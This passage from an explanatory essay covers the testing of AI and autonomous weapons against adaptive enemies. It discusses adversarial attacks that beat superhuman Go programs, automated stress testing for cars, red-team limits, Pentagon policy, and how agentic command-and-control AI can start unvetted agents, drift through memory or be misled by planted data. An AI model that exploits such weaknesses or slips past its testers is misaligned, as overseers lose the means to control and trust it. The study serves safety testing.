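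People could repeat the attacker's wins. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90 per cent of the time, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs. The trained attacker adapted far less well to other programs, winning only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo without further training.

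### Repairs that stopped the old attacks

Players can easily teach a beginner to avoid the ring trick, but training did not reliably protect KataGo, a superhuman program. In December 2022, its developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games in one test. But after further training against the improved program, the attacker won 47 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

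Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which they alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The third was a new Go program they built with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, because some people suspected that KataGo's design judged groups of stones too locally. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

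| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attackers used some version of the ring. The exception was the first, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, one of the newer attacks is hard for people to learn, but a human expert could repeat several of the others.

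The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race program won only 4 per cent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. A different attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing, won 42 per cent at the highest setting.

The arms race also shows that testing against known attacks can mislead. Each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95 per cent of games, and the last defender could beat every earlier attacker. Anyone who tested it only against those attackers would have thought the problem nearly solved. Tseng and colleagues needed 18 times as much computing to find the attacks as to train against them.

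There may be two ways to defend a program against opponents who search for its weaknesses. If developers could find attacks faster, they might collect so many that a program trained on all of them would have few weaknesses left. A program could also keep learning while in use, so that attackers no longer have a fixed target. For a weapon, continued learning would create a new problem, because the software in the field would no longer be the software that the testers had examined.

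Researchers have since found no general solution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of training game-playing programs, then trains an exploiter against each resulting program. Programs that had practised against a varied pool of opponents were harder to exploit than those trained alone, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. Searching for weaknesses is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a way to find, without training a new opponent, situations in which a program plays badly.

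In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents, programs that write software, attack and defend a simulated self-driving car and a simulated walking robot over eight rounds. The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in six. Its defence held against all five attackers in the third round, but in the fourth an attacker deliberately triggered a precaution built into that defence, and the car crashed. The walking robot did worse, finishing its walk in only 11 of 90 trials with attacks that would have stopped it if undefended.

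These attackers could already send messages inside the robot's software and read the defence they had last faced, whereas an enemy would have to break in first. Each experiment was also a single run with a simple task, so the exact figures may not mean much. But as in the Go results, defences stopped particular attacks and new attacks then got around them.

### From the game board to the strait

The Go experiments show that a system can perform superbly on average, be in public use for years, and still have a flaw that lets a weak opponent beat it almost every time. Not every weapon necessarily has such a flaw, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

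In some ways, defending a Go program should have been easy, because the attacker can only place a stone or pass, both sides see the whole board, and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. An enemy at sea can also change its equipment, hide, or bring more boats.

In other ways Go was easy for the attackers. They could practise against an exact copy of their target, and their simulator was perfect because the rules of Go are complete. A navy looking for flaws in its rival's boat has to capture one or build an imitation, and a tactic that works against the imitation may fail at sea. The poor results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo give some idea of how much less effective an attack can be when the target differs from the one it was trained on.

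Still, a low success rate may be good enough for an enemy with cheap drones. If a tactic works 6.1 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, then the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.939²⁰ ≈ 0.72

Secrecy may also protect a weapon less than these percentages suggest. The Go expert understood why the trick worked and could therefore use it against a bot whose network the researchers had no special access to. An enemy who understands the flaw in one type of boat could look for the same flaw in its successor.

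### How driving researchers automate the search

Engineers who test cars and aircraft already use programs that search for failures. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe one such method. A learning program controls everything around the tested system and looks for the sequence of events that solves

maximise P(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is a failure

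Here *s* is the situation at each step, *a* is what the surroundings do next, and P is the probability of the whole sequence. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

In one example, a car approaches a crossing at 11.2 m/s from 35 metres away while a pedestrian walks across. The program controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. If it causes a collision, it gets no further penalty. If time runs out first, it gets a large penalty that increases with the pedestrian's final distance from the car. Basing the penalty on distance guides the program towards collisions, which can shorten the search. At every step before the end, the program also gets a penalty that is larger for less probable actions, and −ln P(*a*) is a natural choice. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the collision with the smallest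 total penalty is the most likely one.

For example, suppose that the car hits the pedestrian in two kinds of event:

- the pedestrian hesitates three times, each with a probability of 1 in 10, for a total penalty of 3 × 2.3 = 6.9;
- the pedestrian turns round and sprints back in front of the car, with a probability of 1 in a million, for a penalty of 13.8.

The program reports the hesitation rather than the sprint. A carmaker wants this result because hesitant pedestrians are far more common and no other sequence that ends in a collision is more likely, although many unlikely sequences could add up to a larger risk. An enemy has no reason to prefer the hesitation to the sprint, since both end in a collision.

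Koren and colleagues caution that the method needs accurate models of everyone involved. A navy may have good models of waves and its own sensors, but not of how often a rival's boat makes each possible move. The navy could adapt the method by penalizing unlikely weather and sensor errors but not unlikely enemy moves. The program would then look for the most likely weather and sensor errors under which some enemy move, however unusual, defeats the navy's boat.

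### Adversaries who have to behave

Other researchers train the surrounding vehicles to be hostile, but only up to a point. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, put a simulated car among three others that tried to spoil its lane change. They gave these attackers the reward

attacker's reward = −(tested car's reward) + β × (rule penalty)

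The tested car scores 100 for completing the lane change and −50 for a collision, plus a small bonus for speed. The rule penalty is −50 if an attacker breaks traffic law and zero otherwise. β (beta) sets how much weight the attackers give this penalty.

If ramming counts as one violation and the speed bonus is ignored, an attacker that illegally rams the car gets 50 − 50 = 0 when β is 1, so it gains nothing by ramming. It gets the full 50 only if it causes a crash while obeying the law. When β is 0.1, illegal ramming gets it 50 − 5 = 45, almost as much as a legal crash.

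Even with β at 1, a car that had learned to change lanes by reinforcement learning crashed in 90.6 per cent of runs among the attackers, though it had succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic. A second car, which followed hand-written rules about safe gaps, avoided most crashes but completed only 7.1 per cent of its lane changes because the attackers boxed it in.

The crash rate was much higher with β at 0.1. The car behind learned to accelerate suddenly and hit the tested car, even though the crash would have been its own fault. Chen and colleagues consider such crashes uninformative because they would rarely happen in real traffic.

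Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, write the limit as a formal condition. Their search has to find behaviour in which

every attacker satisfies φ, and the tested car violates ψ

where φ (phi) describes reasonable conduct by the attackers, and ψ (psi) is what the car must achieve. Without φ, they warn, the search produces "trivial violations". In a simple chase on a grid, for instance, an attacker that could jump straight to its target's square would always win, and nobody would learn anything. On a motorway, they think it reasonable to assume that the car ahead obeys traffic law and does not drive backwards.

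No vehicle can jump across the map, so a military tester should keep that limit. But any vehicle with a reverse gear can drive backwards on a motorway, and only law and self-preservation make this rare. A tester who copied all of φ from a driving study would exclude ramming, blocking and feints, which are among the first things an enemy would try. For a military test, φ should rule out only what the enemy's equipment can't do.

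An attacker that is free to ram may discover ramming within minutes and then repeat it, so the tester finds the same weakness a thousand times. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training 100 separate attackers against each car, stopping each one once it had found a way to cause trouble, and sorting the results into groups. A navy could do the same without the traffic rules and get a list of different weaknesses.

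### From braking tests to jamming

In August 2026, researchers at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, proposed reusing driving-test software for defence in *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026). They start from OpenSBT, which automatically searches for situations in which a driving system fails. OpenSBT's developers have tried it on emergency braking in two simulators, one of them with the car-parts maker DENSO. In these tests, it searches for situations that bring the car closer to a collision.

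The proposal is to keep the same search method but use it to find cases in which jamming or false signals cause a drone to navigate badly or misidentify a target, rather than near-collisions. Researchers would begin with small studies in 2026 and 2027, then turn the failures they find into an open benchmark by 2029.

The idea is sound within limits. An automated search can examine many more cases than a person could, and a failure found in simulation costs far less than one in the field. But Sofia and colleagues acknowledge that the validation so far covers only ordinary faults and edge cases. They still have to add jamming, spoofing and loss of sensors, and they describe this step as redirecting existing methods, not building new ones, which seems optimistic. The search may carry over easily, but a simulator built for braking tests has good models of tyres and road users, not of an enemy's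 jammers. Someone would have to add those from a threat model, and the search could then find only failures caused by the kinds of jamming that the threat model includes. fortiss maintains the tool and is offering its services to defence customers, so it has an interest in the plan.

### Can a red team stand in for the enemy?

A red team is a group of people or programs that plays the enemy in a test for its own side. When it makes the real boat fail, it shows that the boat can fail that way, whatever the actual enemy is planning. If the failure has occurred only in simulation, engineers can repeat the same events on the water to check whether the real boat fails too.

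A red team that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Game theorists measure a strategy's weakness by its exploitability:

exploitability = best average score any opponent can get against it − value of the game

The value of the game is what the attackers would average if both sides played perfectly. For the warship with one gun, it was 50 hits in 100 attacks. A captain who always covers the stern allows 80 hits, so the exploitability is 30. A red team that never thinks of attacking the bow will attack the stern, score 40 hits and report that the captain allows fewer hits than perfect play would. A red team's best result is only a lower limit on what an enemy could achieve, and here an enemy who attacked the bow would score twice as many hits.

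How much a clean result should reassure a commander depends on how good the red team is at finding flaws. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 50 per cent chance that the boat has a flaw an enemy could exploit. If the red team would find such a flaw with probability *d*, the chance that there is one even though the team found nothing is

(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

- for a team that would find it nine times out of ten, this is 9 per cent;
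- for a team that would find it once in ten times, it is 47 per cent.

The second result hardly justifies running the test. Nobody knows *d* for a kind of flaw that hasn't been seen yet. For the ring trick, *d* was close to zero in years of games by strong players, and it was also close to zero when the runner faced random opponents.

Unlike an enemy, a red team can read the boat's software, run as many copies as its budget allows and ask the designers what worries them. But it is also likely to share the designers' assumptions, and it has to stop when the boat goes into service. The enemy can keep searching for years after that, with better tools. A red team should therefore repeat the whole search after every important repair. Replaying only its old attacks can make a failed repair look successful, as it would have with the Go defences.

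People and programs also miss different weaknesses. A program found the ring trick when thousands of players had not, because it tried playing badly in millions of ways. But a sailor might think of towing a net across the channel, which a program couldn't find if no programmer had included it in the simulator. Using both is better than using either alone, and people can build on what a search finds, as the Go expert did by learning from the program's games.

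For the two boats in the strait, a navy could search for any harmless manoeuvre that makes its own boat jam or fire on another vessel, rather than for ways to sink it. The navy would not need the rival's software, because the search can try every movement and signal that the rival's equipment could produce. It might well find that its boat's software classifies a sharp turn to avoid a fishing net as an attack, which engineers could correct before the boat went to sea.

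The search becomes less reliable once the other boat responds. If the navy considers every possible response at each step, almost any encounter could end in a battle. Otherwise, it has to rely on its best guess about the rival.

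## What military testing can still establish

On paper, the US military asks more of weapons testers than the United Nations asks of carmakers. Its main rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A carmaker does not have to answer for unforeseeable behaviour by other drivers, but the directive's definition of failure includes failures that an enemy causes with jamming, false signals or decoys. A weapon that attacks a decoy has therefore failed even if its software ran exactly as written.

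The directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence. It also does not specify which countermeasures are realistic, so testers still depend on a threat model. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve a weapon before its development and again before its use. They must repeat both reviews if the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

An American version of the patrol boats in the strait might avoid these reviews. The directive exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment rather than people, if an operator supervises them and can stop an attack. The testing requirements still apply, but outsiders cannot easily find out how well a weapon met them. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

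The January 2023 text of the directive is the latest public version. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for standard test methods and a plan that includes an AI test range, much as Cummings had proposed. The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

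Britain and NATO focus on the person in charge. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British rule of November 2024 as requiring "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases help settle who is accountable for an attack, but a tester cannot use them to work out which jammers a weapon must withstand.

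The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, oversees tests of major weapons and judges whether the tests were realistic. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He called some of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut mainly weakens the independent check on their results.

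The administration's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Yet in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the same office to ensure that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses.

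### AI agents in command posts

AI agents pose a further difficulty for military testers. These programs pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own tools and sources, and may remember earlier tasks. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what such a promise can mean. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these practices make eight assumptions about the system under test:

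- testers can mark out the range of things it might do;
- they can specify its inputs;
- they know in advance which other systems it will connect to;
- it behaves in a repeatable way;
- test results stay current;
- its objectives do not shift;
- results for the parts carry over to the whole;
- people can supervise it.

Agents weaken all eight. An agent may pick a database that no tester knew about, or start a second agent after officials have certified the first. An agent that keeps a memory can change from week to week even though nobody has updated it. Long tasks also make single results less informative. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). In reality the steps are not independent, because each result feeds into the next.

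Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case, which is much like a carmaker's safety case, into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. They place the weakness in the argument, because even if a test is careful and its result correct, the agent in service may no longer be similar enough to the agent that was tested for the result to apply.

Richard and colleagues then drew up ten claims that a tester might try to support. Three concern whether the agent stays within a defined mission, does the right thing at each step and obeys limits that software enforces while it runs. Three more concern detecting, diagnosing and correcting changes in its behaviour. The remaining four concern groups of agents, including how errors spread between them. They found that documented methods do not support broad claims about a whole system's behaviour, but that testers can support narrower ones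 if the methods mature.

For a stated kind of mission and five named databases, testers might be able to show that an agent never sends an order that an officer has not approved, but no available test could show that it will give a commander sound advice in a crisis. Richard and colleagues did not assess whether people can supervise agents, because that requires experiments with human operators.

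Their eight assumptions describe the tested system more than the enemy. They mention manipulation by an adversary as one of the things that make command difficult, but an agent could satisfy all eight and still mislead a commander because an enemy planted false reports in its databases. They also leave out rule-based programs and older kinds of machine learning. A patrol boat that follows a few fixed rules may be easy to specify, repeatable and stable, and still open fire because a rival vessel turned to avoid a fishing net. Agents therefore add a second problem to the one an armed opponent creates, and solving one would not solve the other.

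### How much a claim depends on the enemy

Narrowing a claim is also useful in weapons testing. A tester can sort claims by how much knowledge of the enemy each one requires.

Military testing can still establish some claims that don't depend on what an enemy does. For example, a munition may have to disarm itself 30 minutes after launch. Heat, vibration and manufacturing defects can stop its timer, and engineers can reproduce all of these on a test bench. If 3,000 timers work without a failure, the 3/*n* rule bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. The rule is valid here because an enemy does not choose which timers have defects. If a munition has two timers of that quality and their failures are independent, both would fail in only about one in a million launches. The failures would not be independent if both timers used chips from the same bad batch.

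The timer also needs protection from interference. If it gets the time from satellite signals, an enemy who can imitate them can make it register that only five minutes have passed. A quartz clock inside the munition is much harder to interfere with. Designers can also make the munition need battery power to explode, as they do with some landmines, so that it becomes inert once the battery is flat. None of these measures shows that the munition will attack the right targets during its 30 minutes.

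Other claims hold only against stated enemy actions. A navy might claim that its boat keeps its course while a 100-watt jammer 10 kilometres away tries to drown out satellite navigation. In open air, the strength of a jamming signal is proportional to

power of the jammer / distance²

A test against a 100-watt jammer at 10 kilometres also covers a 1-watt jammer at 1 kilometre, because the two signals are equally strong at the receiver. It gives no assurance against the 100-watt jammer at 1 kilometre, whose signal is 100 times as strong. The Excalibur shell's jamming tests in Arizona supported a claim limited to the conditions tested. A red team's results also support a limited claim, since they cover only the kinds of attack it tried.

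How much such a claim is worth in use depends on whether the enemy stays within it. If *r* is the failure rate against the stated actions and *c* is the chance that the enemy does something else, then

chance of failure ≤ (1 − *c*) × *r* + *c*

The formula assumes, pessimistically, that the weapon always fails against anything unstated. Suppose testers estimate *r* at 1 in 1,000 and intelligence officers estimate *c* at 10 per cent. The bound is then about 10.1 per cent. A thousand times as much testing could reduce *r* to 1 in a million, but that would lower the bound only to 10.0 per cent. The navy would do better to spend the money finding out what jammers its rival has.

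The hardest claims to support are about how two hidden systems will behave together, such as the claim that if the two boats meet in a crisis, neither will fire missiles. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but they can do this only with the systems they have, which don't include the rival's boat.

A navy can sometimes replace part of such a claim with one about its own boat. For instance, it could build the boat to launch a missile only if an officer has approved the launch within the last five minutes. If the mechanism is well protected, this restriction holds whatever the other boat does. The other boat may still fire first, but jamming alone could no longer make the navy's boat fire, as it did in the strait. An incidents agreement would also help, by stating a rival's promised limits in terms of actions.

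### What limits buy and what they cost

Restricting what a weapon can do lets testers check more of the claims about it, but usually makes it less useful militarily. The directive already requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.

To stay within a limit on area, a weapon must be able to determine its position, and an enemy can interfere with that. A boat that loses satellite navigation can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows over time. In a hypothetical example, if a navy wants to confine a boat to a zone 20 kilometres wide during a three-hour patrol, and the error grows by up to 1 kilometre an hour, the programmed boundary has to lie 3 kilometres inside the real one on each side. That leaves the boat 14 kilometres to patrol. The boat also cannot pursue anyone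 across the line, so an enemy who discovers where the line is can wait beyond it and shoot.

Time limits matter a lot because the area a weapon can reach grows with the square of the time it has. A drone that flies at 100 km/h can reach any point within 50 kilometres in half an hour, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. In three hours it can reach 36 times as much. But a time limit also restricts how long the weapon can wait for a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds radars by their signals and destroys them. A radar crew that expects such a drone can switch off its radar until the drone's time runs out, but the crew can't use the radar during that period, which may be all the attacker needs.

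Commanders can also limit the targets. A weapon that may attack only ships of one class will spare most other things, if it can tell them apart. This limit depends on the enemy more than a timer does, because the enemy can disguise its ships or put missiles on fishing boats that are not on the target list. Even a narrow list can become vague during an attack. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks targets that an operator has selected, which may include a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack such a formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks nearby that might have belonged to the formation.

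A cap on the rate of fire limits what Scharre calls damage potential. Suppose a boat carries eight missiles and its officers need five minutes to notice and stop a mistake. Without a cap, the boat could launch all eight. With a cap of one missile every two minutes, it could launch at most three, at the start and after two and four minutes. A navy with 20 such boats has to count them together, because the same flaw could make each boat launch three missiles, for a total of 60.

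The obvious drawback of the cap is that if ten explosive drone boats arrived within a minute, the boat could fire at only one of them. A navy might therefore exempt shooting down incoming missiles from the cap, because doing so doesn't sink a ship. The boat's software would then have to recognise incoming missiles correctly, and an enemy could try to make something harmless look like one.

Engineers can enforce a cap with a small separate program, a limiter, that sits between the main software and the launcher. Suppose the limiter keeps track of

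- the seconds since the last launch, from 0 to 120;
- the number of missiles left, from 0 to 8;
- whether the radio link works;
- whether an officer has approved a launch.

The limiter has 121 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 4,356 possible states, and testers can try every one, so Parnas's objection that large programs have too many states to test does not apply. Developers can also replace the main software every week without invalidating the limiter's tests, as long as updates cannot alter the limiter. The limiter guarantees only that the main software cannot launch too fast, not that a launch is wise.

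### Human approval

The strictest common limit is to require a person to approve each attack, and many forces impose it on weapons that could act alone. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius drone, which could by some measures find and attack targets by itself. An operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's head that Just Security cites.

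Just Security notes that, for some weapons, only doctrine and policy require a person to approve each attack. A commander under pressure could drop that requirement with an order. Tests run with human approval would be poor evidence of how the weapon would behave without it, because the operators may have been rejecting the weapon's mistakes. If officials expect anyone to drop the requirement in wartime, they should ask for tests both with and without human approval before the war.

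Getting approval to fire takes time, which a ship may not have when missiles are seconds away. It also requires a radio link. If the enemy jams that link, a boat that needs approval cannot fire, so requiring approval gives the enemy another reason to jam.

An officer's approval also doesn't guarantee much judgement. If 20 boats each send an officer one request a minute, he or she has three seconds for each. Richard and colleagues warn that "human oversight cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator", since agents can be opaque, change over time and pass work on to other agents. The officer usually sees the enemy through the same software that proposes the attack. In the strait, the screen might show a hostile turn followed by jamming, and even a careful officer might approve the missile.

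The Senate committee's bill would require weapons to give their controllers enough monitoring data, keep records of how they selected targets, and include a fail-safe way for a person to take manual control. A navy can test most of these functions without knowing anything about its rival, but it needs such knowledge to test whether the monitoring data describe the rival's boat correctly, which matters most here.

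### Evidence with an expiry date

People should rely on a test result only for a limited time. Richard and colleagues recommend that officials set conditions under which evidence expires and name someone to take responsibility for the uncertainty that remains. In their view, as the evidence ages, officials have to renew the decision to put a system into service.

The simplest condition is a date. Suppose that an enemy has a constant chance *h* of making an important change in any week. The chance that the tested conditions still hold after *t* weeks is

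(1 − *h*)ᵗ

If officials want this chance to stay at 90 per cent or more, then

- with *h* at 5 per cent, as it might be in an active war, the evidence lasts about two weeks (0.95² ≈ 0.90);
- with *h* at 0.2 per cent, as it might be in a quiet peace, it lasts about a year (0.998⁵² ≈ 0.90).

Intelligence officers estimate *h* by judgement, so the date is no more exact than their guess. Setting a date only ensures that someone states the guess openly and reviews it when the date arrives.

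Events can make evidence invalid sooner. The directive requires new reviews after a substantial change in expected countermeasures, and monitoring to detect changes in the environment. A sudden fall in a weapon's success rate would also be a sensible trigger for review, but it may come only after the enemy has benefited from the change that caused it, as with the Patriots over Ukraine.

Peacetime monitoring cannot detect a mode that a rival has never used. A navy could therefore set every claim based on the rival's peacetime behaviour to expire at the first hostile shot. Claims about timers and limiters would still hold.

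When test evidence goes out of date, a force must decide whether to keep using the weapon. Withdrawing it would be the safest response but would sacrifice the most military advantage, since the enemy may have changed its methods because the weapon was working. The force could instead keep it in service under tighter limits, for instance by requiring human approval until new tests are complete. An enemy who learned of this rule might stage visible changes, such as fitting dummy antennas, to trigger these limits.

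### Repairs that take days and exchanges that take minutes

The Department of War expects to correct its AI systems quickly while they are in use, and Parnas thought that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The directive also requires testers to show, before a weapon enters service, that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Whether a repair comes in time depends on how long it takes and how long the fight lasts.

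In 2022 Russia jammed Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces relied on. Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, said that Starlink's operator, SpaceX, had changed the software and defeated the jamming by the day after it was reported. Starlink was unusually easy to repair because SpaceX could both detect the problem and send the update through its own network.

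Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2024 that the United States had stopped sending the Excalibur shell because it missed so often. A shell has no network connection for reporting a miss or receiving new software.

Delivering a software correction can also take longer than writing it. During the 1991 Gulf War, Israeli users warned the US Army on 11 February that the Patriot's tracking became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Programmers released a correction on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, until 26 February, the day after an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery that should have engaged the missile had been running for about 100 hours, and a rounding error had put its clock off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched in the wrong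 place.

In a long war, repair times determine how much of the time a weapon works. If it works for *w* days before the enemy finds a countermeasure, and each repair takes *T* days, the share is

*w* / (*w* + *T*)

Patt put *w* at about two weeks. With that figure,

- a one-day repair like Starlink's keeps the weapon working 93 per cent of the time;
- a 15-day repair like the Patriot's, from warning to delivery, gives 48 per cent;
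- six months, the typical time to update an American radar library, gives about 7 per cent.

These figures are only a rough guide because they are based on the assumptions that every repair works and that every new countermeasure takes equally long to arrive, but they do support the department's emphasis on speed. For a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, fights the same enemy every day and sends back video of its failures, fast repair may be worth more than another month of tests. This is because its losses are bearable and provide evidence for improving the next version.

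A fast repair must not break features that worked. The directive requires testers to check after each change that critical safety features have not deteriorated. These checks take time, which is a good reason to keep timers and limiters separate from the software that changes every week.

None of this helps in a first encounter that lasts minutes. If the boats in the strait exchange fire for four minutes and a repair takes a day, the fight will be over long before the repair is finished. The navies would learn exactly what had gone wrong and might correct it before their boats met again, but by then the two governments could be at war.

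Stopping a fleet is much faster than repairing it. Officers who see one boat fire without cause could order the other 19 to hold their fire within minutes, long before anyone understands the fault. They can do this only if engineers have built in the order and somebody has practised giving it. A navy can measure how long its boats take to cease fire after the order, and it can test what they do when the order doesn't get through.

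A navy faces a difficult choice about what an uncrewed boat should do when it loses contact. If the boat holds its fire, a rival can disarm it by jamming, but if it keeps fighting, jamming removes the only means of stopping it. During a war, a navy may reasonably prefer a boat that keeps fighting. In a crisis, the boat should hold its fire, because losing a boat with nobody on board is far better than a war that neither government wants. A tester can check that the boat holds its fire when it loses contact.
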